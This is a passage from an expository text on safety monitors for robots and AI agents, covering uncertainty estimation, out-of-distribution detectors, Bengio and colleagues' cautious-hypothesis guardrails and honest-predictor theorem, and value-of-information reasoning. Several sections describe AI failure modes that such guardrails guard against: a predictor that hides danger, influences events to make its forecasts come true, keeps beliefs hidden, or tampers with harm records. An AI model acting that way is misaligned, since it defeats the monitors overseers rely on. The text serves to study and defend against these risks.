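Feedback is harder to get for predictions of violations than for predictions of the next image. A prediction with a five-second horizon can only be checked five seconds later, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that the feedback may no longer be useful by then. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether a violation would have followed.

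*CoSMO* (2026), a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, tolerates a changing world and late feedback from an expert. Its guarantee applies only once the map's vocabulary contains the true label of everything relevant to safety. For example, it doesn't cover a loose trolley behind a van until someone adds "trolley" to the vocabulary.

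## Observations unlike the data

A monitor can encounter three kinds of novelty at a parked van. The first is an unfamiliar appearance. If every van in the robot's records was white and the next one is bright pink, pedestrians still step out from behind it as often as from behind a white one, so the learned rules apply and the predicted violation probability of 0.06 is still correct. The second is a change in the rules. If the van is white but a playground has opened nearby, pedestrians might step out with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The scene looks familiar, but the true violation probability is now 0.12. The third is an event that none of the robot's models allows for, such as a loose trolley rolling into the road.

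*Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) proves a bound on a learner's epistemic error, with separate terms for scarce data, distribution shift and limits on the models the learner can express. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, the error from scarce data vanishes with unlimited data, while the error from using the wrong type of model persists until someone corrects the assumptions.

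The estimators described so far differ in which kind of novelty they can register.

| What the monitor computes | Pink van | Playground | Trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, density or reconstruction error of the picture | Yes, unless its features ignore colour | No | Only if the trolley is visible and looks unusual |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Usually | No | Only if the members disagree about it |
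| Ranges for a list of known transitions | No | Only after new records arrive | No |
| Predictions compared with outcomes | Only if the prediction is wrong | Yes, after enough errors | Only afterwards, if the record has a place for it |

As on the street near a school, the pictures give no sign of the change. Outcomes can reveal it, but slowly. Suppose an engineer starts with even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 for a violation probability of 0.12 over one of 0.06. If 0.12 is correct, each van adds on average

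0.12 × ln(0.12/0.06) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.94) = 0.025

to the logarithm of the odds. Reaching ln 20, which is 3.0, therefore takes about 120 vans, and by then about 14 pedestrians have stepped out. If a rear camera also counts the pedestrians who stayed put, about 80 vans are enough. Feedback comes much faster when a robot predicts its own motion, which is why the filter of Cao and Bansal could react to slippery ground at once.

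### How detectors of unfamiliar input work

A detector of unfamiliar input gives each input a score that should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, list the main families. They include ensembles and measures of distance from the training data, which also serve to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and two others:

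- A density detector fits a probability distribution to the training inputs and flags inputs to which that distribution gives a low probability.
- A reconstruction detector trains a network to compress inputs and rebuild them. The network learns to rebuild only the kinds of input it has practised on, so a large error suggests something new.

The best-known distance measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in units of the data's own spread. Suppose the recorded vans average 5 metres in length with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2 metres in height with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that length and height vary independently. A van 6 metres long and 2.3 metres high then has a distance of

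√((1 / 0.5)² + (0.3 / 0.1)²) = √13 = 3.6

An extra 30 centimetres of height counts for more than an extra metre of length, because the recorded heights vary less. The full formula also corrects for features that vary together.

A designer still has to decide which score is too high. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out runs of the robot, so that familiar movements stay below it at a chosen rate. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many hazards the detector will catch, because a calibration set cannot contain hazards that nobody has recorded.

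Seo and colleagues also show that the choice of what to score matters. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two zones, but the data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted image looked ordinary, so a detector that scored only predicted states would have missed the problem. They instead score the transition, meaning the current state together with the proposed action. The members of an ensemble trained to predict the next state tend to disagree about transitions absent from their training data. The score measures this disagreement, and is the epistemic part of the entropy split, computed with a different entropy formula.

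The safety filter then treats every transition above the threshold as a failure and steers the robot away from it. The filter steered away from hazards in time both in simulation and on a robot arm, including in a game of Jenga where the training data covered few of the ways the tower can fall. But because it treats the unfamiliar as unsafe, the robot would also stop for harmless things missing from its training data, such as a pink van.

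### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well novelty predicts failure in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each detector used the model's internal activations to predict whether a run would fail, including on some tasks absent from the detectors' training data. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

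The table shows a control model called OpenVLA on simulated household tasks, and a real robot arm in a kitchen setting.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real kitchen, seen tasks | Real kitchen, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0% | 51.3% | 77.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 75.8% | 63.9% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| Random network distillation | 52.6% | 50.9% | 67.9% | 61.5% |
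| Density estimate (LogpZO) | 65.8% | 54.5% | 89.5% | 83.7% |
| Trained on failures (Hide-and-Seek) | 85.2% | 83.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the imitation error as the score. Hide-and-Seek learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. It trains a small network so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one.

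A plausible explanation for the drop on new tasks is that almost everything in a new task is unfamiliar, including the runs that succeed, so a high novelty score no longer separates failures from successes. Park and colleagues adapted the novelty detectors to use recorded failures, so the comparison does not favour their method in that respect.

The ranking did not hold everywhere. On a second simulated benchmark with another control model, the distance to the nearest examples scored 70.4% on new tasks, almost level with Hide-and-Seek at 71.3%. All the figures are averages over three runs, and results varied considerably between runs. More importantly, a detector trained on failures needs failures to learn from, and these robots failed often. OpenVLA failed in 49% of its runs and the real robot in 36% of its kitchen runs. For a driverless car whose violations are rare, novelty may be the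 only signal available.

Other methods therefore try to make novelty a better sign of danger. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that needs only a few successful runs. It scores the novelty of observations using the control policy's internal features, so differences that the policy ignores, such as the colour of a van, should matter less. It adds these scores over a sliding window, because one strange image may be harmless but several in a row tend to cause compounding errors. The detector combines the total with a measure of uncertainty about the robot's next action.

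Failures can also happen when the observations are familiar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that many small, related errors can add up over a run even when no single input looks unusual, and that a robot may stall because its policy keeps giving the same output. A monitor that checks one image at a time would miss the stall, because each image looks normal.

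### When every model is wrong

The trolley is a case of misspecification, in which none of the models under consideration is correct. In *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain what ordinary estimators do in such cases. Suppose a network predicts a braking distance and its variance, the true noise has a variance of 0.01, and the predicted mean is wrong by 0.5. The variance that best fits the data is then

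0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26

because the network counts its own error as noise. If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, the members agree, and the ensemble reports an aleatoric variance of 0.26 and no epistemic variance. In fact 0.25 of that variance is due to ignorance. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in an ensemble trained on a curve that was hard to learn on one side. There the true noise was close to zero, but the ensemble reported substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty.

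Bayesian updating can also lead to confidence in a wrong hypothesis. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be adapted to pedestrians. Suppose pedestrians step into the street with probability 0.5, but the robot considers only the rates 0.3 and 0.7 and starts with equal confidence in both. Each pedestrian who steps out multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each one who stays put divides them by 7/3. If 55 of the first 100 pedestrians step out, which is an ordinary result, the odds reach (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If 45 step out, the odds are just as strong in favour of 0.3. As records accumulate, the robot's confidence swings between the two wrong rates forever, and its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero most of the time.

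Comparing the data with the best available model would expose this mistake. If the rate were 0.7, 55 step-outs among 100 pedestrians would be more than three standard deviations below the expected 70. The same comparison can reveal some misspecification that the spread between models does not show.

No such check is certain to reveal the trolley, because a detector can use only the observations and models it has. Until the trolley moves, the observations are the same as they would be with no trolley behind the van, so every score is the same too. Once it has rolled out, an unusual image or outcome might reveal it, but a log with entries only for "pedestrian" and "nobody" may record the event under the wrong heading. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where effects nobody has listed can bias a measurement without showing up in the usual diagnostics.

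### Choosing a cautious hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues propose a monitor that spreads its belief over many hypotheses about the world and acts on a pessimistic one. They compare the hypotheses to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a correct minority view. Listening only to the most alarmed member is safe but may rule out every action. As a compromise, they weight each member's alarm by how plausible that member's theory is.

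Suppose a robot has three hypotheses about a street. The posterior probability is the probability of each hypothesis after the data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Harm probability if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Busy street | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Street party | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average harm probability is the sum of the products, 0.045. This is below the alarm threshold of 0.05, so a monitor that reports the average lets the robot drive on. The cautious rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product, the busy street, and reports its harm probability of 0.3, so the robot slows down.

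Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this report is at least as high as the true harm probability. The proof takes a few steps:

1. With enough independent data from an unchanging source, the true hypothesis ends up with the highest posterior probability.
2. By the rule, the product for the chosen hypothesis is at least as large as the product for the true one.
3. The chosen hypothesis has no higher a posterior probability than the true one, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

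The result holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior probability above zero and there is enough data. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. If the street party is real, the first step has not happened yet, because the posterior probability of a street party is only 0.01. The true probability of harm is then 0.9, which is three times the cautious report and twenty times the average.

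More data would correct this, but that data would include actual violations. If the robot's observations are the outcomes, one violation changes the posteriors to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the busy street and the street party tie, each with a product of 0.18. After a second violation, the rule picks the street party.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true hypothesis is not on the list, the posterior settles on the listed hypotheses closest to the truth. The cautious report then bounds the harm under those hypotheses, so the bound does not cover harm from a trolley if none of them includes one.

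### A bound for changing data

A robot that learns while it acts does not collect independent data, because its earlier observations affect where it goes next. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, based on the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior. If the world follows the true hypothesis, this number never rises on average, so by a standard inequality it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value.

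Suppose the true hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.1. The reciprocal starts at 10 and, with probability at least 90%, stays below 100, so the posterior stays above 0.01. The largest product in the table is 0.027, and the true hypothesis's own product cannot exceed it. The true harm probability is therefore at most

0.027 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.7

A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. More evidence for the quiet street would not help, because even if the posterior of that hypothesis reached 1, the largest product would be 0.01 and the bound would be exactly 1.

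A tighter version drops the products. It goes through the hypotheses from most to least probable, adding up their posteriors, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own. It then reports the highest harm probability among those it kept. The busy street's posterior is 0.09 out of a total of 0.99, or 9.1%, and the street party's is 0.01 out of 1, or 1%. With α above 0.091 the monitor reports 0.01, with α between 0.01 and 0.091 it reports 0.3, and with a smaller α it reports 0.9.

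The guarantee requires α to be smaller than the failure allowance times the prior on the truth, again 0.1 × 0.1. The guarantee therefore holds only for the report of 0.9. That report covers the street party, but a robot that followed it would stop on a street that is probably quiet.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern, redrawn each episode, determines which features count toward the reward. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

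A guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails that used the two cautious rules with one that used the average over all hypotheses and one that knew the hidden pattern.

The guardrail that knew the pattern had almost no explosions when the limit was low, but many when the limit was 0.1. Even correct estimates do not prevent this, because 25 pulls, each with a 10% risk, result in an explosion in 93% of episodes. The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low limits and many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the one that knew the pattern. The results of the rule with the fraction α depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the rule blocked little and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything and earned little. In between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail,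 sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The rule based on products was similarly overcautious.

The cautious rules did not clearly beat plain averaging, even though the experiment was designed to satisfy the premise about the list, with the true pattern always among the 1,024 possible ones. An even prior gives each pattern a weight of about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees that the report is high enough in at least 1 − 1,024α of cases, which is no guarantee once α exceeds 0.001. The reports were too high far more often than that. For pulls with a true explosion probability of 0.5, however, a large α usually led to reports that were too low, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous pulls.

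Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the records cannot rule out either one. If the guardrail keeps both theories under consideration, and the first counts tampering with the records as harmful, it can block a first attempt at tampering without having seen an earlier example.

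### From the bound to an honest predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build a larger proposal, called Scientist AI, around this idea. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions using those theories, with explicit uncertainty in both. The system is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because more computation brings its training closer to a single best solution. That solution depends on the available data and theories, so computation alone cannot supply evidence about a hazard missing from the data.

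This kind of guardrail depends on honest predictions of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how likely training is to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The training data separates facts from reports, so a claim X on a web page is recorded as "this source claimed X", not "X". Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. For instance, a rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds.

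They define a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after this check, still raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far over the whole period of use. Their main theorem is short:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers deviate from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof only adds up the groups, so the strength of the result depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

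The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful for a neural network, because one wrong generalization can produce thousands of errors in the same direction. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, and a search for dangerous predictors could refute a small *R* but not confirm one.

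The theorem itself assumes only that *C* is finite and that training reaches no predictors that were impossible at the start. The wider case for trusting the guardrail needs more:

- At least one of the causal models under consideration is correct.
- Every future event shares its mechanism with some past event.
- The ideal predictor, used with the same guardrail, keeps the total added risk within the limit.

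The first assumption excludes misspecification. Bengio and colleagues defend it by letting the models include anything that natural language, mathematics or computer code can express, including trolleys. But allowing so many hypotheses weakens the bounds for complex ones. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for the bounds for changing data to be useful. The second assumption allows circumstances to change, as with the playground, but not the underlying laws.

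Many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The third assumption addresses this objection, which also applies to the fifty vans. The theorem doesn't rule out such a buildup, and Bengio and colleagues leave it for designers to check in each application.

Another objection is that a predictor might learn to influence events so that its forecasts come true. They reply that current training uses a fixed dataset and so does not reward influence, although later outcomes may enter the data for a new round of training. A predictor's answers might also leave out some of what it has learned. They partly address this by making it state the intermediate claims behind an answer, each with a probability, but they accept that beliefs it cannot put into words could remain hidden.

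The theorem's most important limit for a safety monitor is that it measures harm by the ideal predictor's probabilities, not the real ones. If the data give no hint of a hazard, a predictor that overlooks it counts as safe. The theorem explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data. The guardrail also uses averaged probabilities, so with the three hypotheses about the street it would start from 0.045 rather than the cautious 0.3.

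### An agent in a new setting

A monitor sometimes has to predict the behaviour of an agent, such as a program that chooses treatments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far a complete record of an agent's behaviour in one setting determines its choices in another. The paper assumes that the agent picks the action it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original setting. The observer does not know how the agent thinks those effects come about.

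In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The patient's blood pressure takes one of two levels, and 40% of patients naturally have the first. Among all patients, 20% have the first level and recover under A, while 40% have the first level and recover under B. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at the first level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

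For the 40% who would have had that level anyway, the record answers the question. For the other 60%, it does not show what would happen if a drug changed their blood pressure. The AI may believe that all of them would recover under a treatment, or none:

- Treatment A works for between 20% and 80% of patients.
- Treatment B works for between 40% and 100%.

The ranges overlap, so the AI might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every observation exactly. In one, A works for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

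The overlap disappears if the new setting was common in the old one. Suppose 90% of patients naturally had the first level, and all of them recovered under B and half under A. Then A works for 45% to 55% of patients and B for 90% to 100%, so the AI will not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows precisely what the new setting changes can rule out an action if and only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case.

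The ranges widen when the observer knows less. In the original example, B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4. This lower limit falls to −0.55 if the AI's predictions may be slightly off, and to −0.64 if the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery in at least 90% of recoveries. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any action from the record.

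These ranges already assume that the observer knows every probability in the original setting exactly. A monitor such as *ProbGuard*, which learns from an agent's past runs, therefore cannot narrow them by recording more runs of the same kind. Runs in other settings can, especially those in which someone deliberately changed the variable in question.

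## When the difference should change a decision

A monitor that cannot narrow its range of plausible probabilities still has to either intervene or let the system continue. At the parked van, the robot with 8 recorded pedestrians and the robot with 998 both predict a violation probability of 0.06. They should act alike if each can only slow down or drive on, chooses once, and should take the action with the lower expected loss, averaged over all the plausible probabilities. Under these conditions, with the losses used earlier of 1 for slowing down and 20 for a violation, driving on has an expected loss of 1.2 for both robots, so both should slow down.

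The arithmetic is correct, and some nuclear risk analysts hold a similar view. According to a report from the US laboratory PNNL, they consider it unimportant whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic if the answer does not affect the findings that matter for a decision. The report turns this into a test, which is to relabel the uncertainties and check whether the findings change. In the van example, they change once the robot has more than two options, crosses more than once, or is judged by something other than the mean.

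### Stopping to look

Suppose the robot can also stop short of the van and raise a camera on a pole to see behind it. If nobody is there, it drives on with no loss. If a pedestrian is there, driving on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the robot slows down, for a loss of 1. A pedestrian is there with probability 0.2, so the average loss after looking is 0.2, compared with 1 for slowing down at every van. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.8.

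A pedestrian in plain view may also step out with probability 0.06. Driving on then has the same expected loss of 1.2, but raising the camera would reveal nothing new, so it has no value. If raising the camera adds a loss of 0.5, the robot should look behind the van but only slow down for the visible pedestrian, although the monitor's output is 0.06 in both cases.

The motion sensor from the earlier example is less informative than the camera, but it also reduces the loss.

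| What the robot observes before acting | Expected loss if a violation costs 20 | Expected loss if a violation costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 | 0.6 |
| One reading of the motion sensor | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| A clear view behind the van | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a violation costs only 10, a clear view is worth 0.4, so a camera that costs 0.5 to raise is no longer worth using.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an observation that adds no loss of its own can never raise the expected loss. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces a forerunner of the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also proved it, in a note published decades after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The observation lets the robot choose the best action for each result instead of one action for every state, and the robot can still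 take the action it would have taken without looking. The proof assumes that the robot updates by Bayes' rule and that looking does not affect what happens. A camera on a pole might startle a pedestrian into moving, and stopping might block a lane, so a designer has to include those effects in the expected loss.

More records can also be useful, but less so than the fall in epistemic uncertainty may suggest. For the robot with 8 recorded pedestrians and a violation cost of 20, slowing down is the better action as long as its mean step-out rate is above 0.25. One more recorded pedestrian would move the mean from 0.3 to either 0.364 or 0.273. Both are above 0.25, so the new record would add information without changing the robot's action. Three more records would change the decision only if all three pedestrians stayed put, which has a probability of 0.38 and would lower the mean to 0.231.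 Averaged over all outcomes, collecting the three records would save about 0.03 per crossing. Statisticians call this average saving the expected value of sample information, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats it as a special case of its own measure of how far new data would reduce uncertainty.

### One error shared by a fleet

The saving of 0.03 looks negligible at one van, but a fleet of robots running the same software repeats the decision. Suppose the fleet drives past 1,000 similar vans without slowing down. In one version of the example, the step-out rate is exactly 0.3. In the other, it is equally likely to be 0.1 at every van or 0.5 at every van.

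| | Rate is 0.3 | Rate is 0.1 or 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 41 |
| Likely outcome | Between 45 and 75 | About 20 or about 100 |
| Probability of more than 80 | Under 1% | About 49% |

The average of 60 is one of the least likely outcomes when the rate is uncertain. The spread comes from all the vans sharing the same error in the rate. If each van had its own rate, chosen independently from 0.1 and 0.5, high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the standard deviation would again be 7.5. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned about this dependence, which appeared earlier when two robots passed the same van. Li and colleagues point out that engineers model the random wind load on a building from historical data, so their model of the randomness is itself uncertain. An error in one region's wind records would affect every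 building designed from them.

An operator could still ignore the difference if it had to commit the fleet to all 1,000 crossings and if the hundredth violation were exactly as bad for it as the first. Both conditions are unrealistic. For example, a regulator might withdraw the operator's licence after 80 violations, which would make the last few far worse than the others.

The operator can also learn the rate and change the plan. If a violation costs 20, slowing down at every van costs 1,000 in total and is the best policy while the rate is unknown. If the operator learned that the rate was 0.1, driving on would cost only 400. If it was 0.5, slowing down would still be best, at a cost of 1,000. The average of these two costs is 700, so learning the rate is worth up to 300. If the rate is known to be 0.3, there is nothing to learn, and slowing down is the better policy throughout.

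How the operator learns the rate also matters. Two violations in the first 20 crossings would shift the odds from even to more than 5 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, but each violation means that somebody entered a moving robot's path. A parked robot with a camera could gather the same evidence without adding to the danger. Of 20 pedestrians standing behind vans, on average about 2 would step out at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher one.

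### A legal limit

Suppose a law forbids robots to drive past a van at full speed if the probability of a violation exceeds 0.10. Whether each robot complies depends on whether the law applies to the average or to an upper bound. According to the robot's second-order distribution, the true probability has a 5% chance of exceeding the one-sided 95% bound.

| | 8 recorded pedestrians | 998 recorded pedestrians |
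|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% upper bound | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.110 | 0.065 |

Both robots comply on average. The robot with 8 records fails under the 95% bound but passes under the 90% bound. The mathematics does not determine which level to use, so a legislator has to decide how strong the evidence must be.

The main advantage of a bound is that it makes the operator responsible for collecting evidence. The robot with 8 records does not need many more. If exactly one of the next four pedestrians steps out, the record becomes 3 out of 12 and the 95% bound falls to 0.099. Under a test of the average, the operator has no reason to collect those four records, because the robot already complies.

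The bound can also favour the more dangerous robot. Suppose a third robot has a violation probability of exactly 0.09, established from a very large record. It passes the 95% test and the robot with 8 records fails, even though the expected number of violations over 1,000 crossings is 90 for the third robot and 60 for the other. A test on the bound limits the probability of approving a dangerous robot, while a test on the average limits the expected number of people harmed, so a regulator who cares about both needs both figures. *Alternative metrics for design decisions* (Hickey and Langley, 2022) develops measures for engineering design that keep epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate.

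Separate figures are easy to misread. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* gives this warning about upper and lower bounds on a probability. An operator who mistook 0.110 for the violation probability would prepare for 110 violations in 1,000 crossings, when the robot's records give an average of 60. As the one-line model of the van showed, the epistemic spread depends on how the designer builds the model, so a law would also have to specify which sources of ignorance the bound must include.

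### Ellsberg's urn

Many people treat well-founded and poorly founded probabilities differently even when they can't gather more evidence and will choose only once. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which reasonable people do so deliberately. In the best-known one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 if a ball drawn at random has a colour named in the bet.

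| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any outcome that is the same under both options. Savage himself made such choices when Ellsberg tested him, and stood by them.

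Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and proposed a rule that fits the choices. It mixes a person's best estimate with the worst case that the evidence allows. Written for losses, it is

score = ρ × expected loss at the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × highest plausible expected loss

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. The action with the lowest score wins. Take a violation cost of 10 and a confidence of 1/4, and use the top of each robot's 95% range as the worst case, which is 0.12 for the robot with 8 records and 0.066 for the other:

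- 8 records: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.05
- 998 records: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.645

Slowing down has a loss of 1, so the robot with 8 records slows down and the one with 998 drives on. If they minimized expected loss alone, both would drive on.

### Is aversion to unknown probabilities rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it is not, because a person who makes Ellsberg's choices will make absurd ones as soon as information arrives in stages. One of their examples can use the same urn. Suppose a person judges every bet by its worst case and plans to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Before the person chooses, somebody offers to say whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the person must choose between red and black. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of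 black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the person picks red and ends up with the "red or yellow" bet they had rejected. Someone who foresees this would pay up to a third of the prize not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

This contradicts Good's theorem because the theorem relies on a single set of probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* confirms that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. A robot that chose actions by their worst case at each step could therefore refuse a free reading from its sensor.

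Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person refuses to listen because they want to commit themselves to "black or yellow", not because they dislike information. Refusing is the only way to commit in this example. If they could fix their choice beforehand, hearing the colour would do no harm. Siniscalchi explains that a theory which allows for every attitude to ambiguity cannot also require both that people carry out the plan they judged best at the start and that their choices depend only on what can still happen. A designer can solve the problem of commitment by writing a plan into a robot's software. But the robot might then act differently in two identical situations because it reached them by different routes, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein count that as another absurdity.

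A separate defence concerns where the probabilities come from. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, describe an official deciding whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that prevents deaths from a virus but can also cause deaths. Nobody knows either probability. Savage's axioms require the official to act as if there were a definite number, but do not determine which. Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit ignorance than to base such a decision on an arbitrary figure. They suggest keeping to an accepted default or preparing for the worst case, and concede that neither is perfectly rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

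The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gilboa and colleagues are most persuasive where there are no relevant data, as with the loose trolley behind the van. The robot with 8 records has data, and its average is not arbitrary, although it depends partly on the uniform prior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are most persuasive about sequences of decisions, like those a monitor makes.

They also offer a simple explanation of Ellsberg's results. Outside the laboratory, an opponent can often manipulate unknown odds, so it is sensible to avoid betting on them. People then carry this habit into experiments where nobody is manipulating the odds. On this account, a regulator has good reason to distrust 8 records if the manufacturer chose which 8 to submit, but not if the records cover the first 8 pedestrians the robot met.

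Experiments in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) also weaken the case for treating the aversion as a settled preference. People showed it when they evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when they evaluated only one. A safety officer might therefore object to the robot with 8 records when it is listed beside the one with 998, yet approve it on another day when it is listed alone. A written rule would prevent that inconsistency, whichever rule the officer chose.

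### What caution costs

Slowing down at 1,000 vans avoids 60 violations. If a violation is 20 times as bad as a slowdown, those violations are as bad as 1,200 slowdowns, so the policy is worthwhile. If a violation is 10 times as bad, they are as bad as only 600 slowdowns, 400 fewer than the policy requires. In either case, 940 of the slowdowns turn out to be unnecessary because no pedestrian would have stepped out.

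*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) judges alarms by the risk at the time rather than by the outcome. A monitor misses an alarm if it does not warn when the risk is above one threshold, and it gives a false alarm if it warns when the risk is below another. In one example, two sequences of road readings carry risks of 13/22 (about 0.59) and 1/10. With both thresholds at 1/4, a correct monitor warns only about the first. By this standard, an alarm at a risk of 0.06 is correct if the threshold is 0.05, even when nobody steps out.

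A monitor that Skurka and colleagues would call cautious can also fail this standard, by warning when the risk is low. *ProbGuard* warned on every safe run at a strict threshold, and the cautious harm bound for changing data could be 1 or higher, which would forbid every action.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose a robot that stops beside the van may cause a cyclist to swerve into traffic, and that this is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. The operator has few records of such stops. If the robot stops, the estimated probability of an accident is 0.03, with an upper bound of 0.12. If it drives on, the estimate is 0.06 and the bound is 0.065. Stopping is therefore the better choice by the estimates but the worse one by the upper bounds. Calculating a bound only for driving on would be the worst of the three methods, because the monitor would treat stopping as free of risk. Likewise, in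 the vaccine example, babies may die whichever option the official takes.

A designer should apply the same rule to every option, including the emergency stop. Stopping a car in fast traffic or having an insulin pump withhold a dose is risky, even though it looks like doing nothing.

### Act, look, ask or stop

The calculations suggest four responses and the conditions under which each makes sense.

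| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Every plausible state and probability favours the same action | Take that action |
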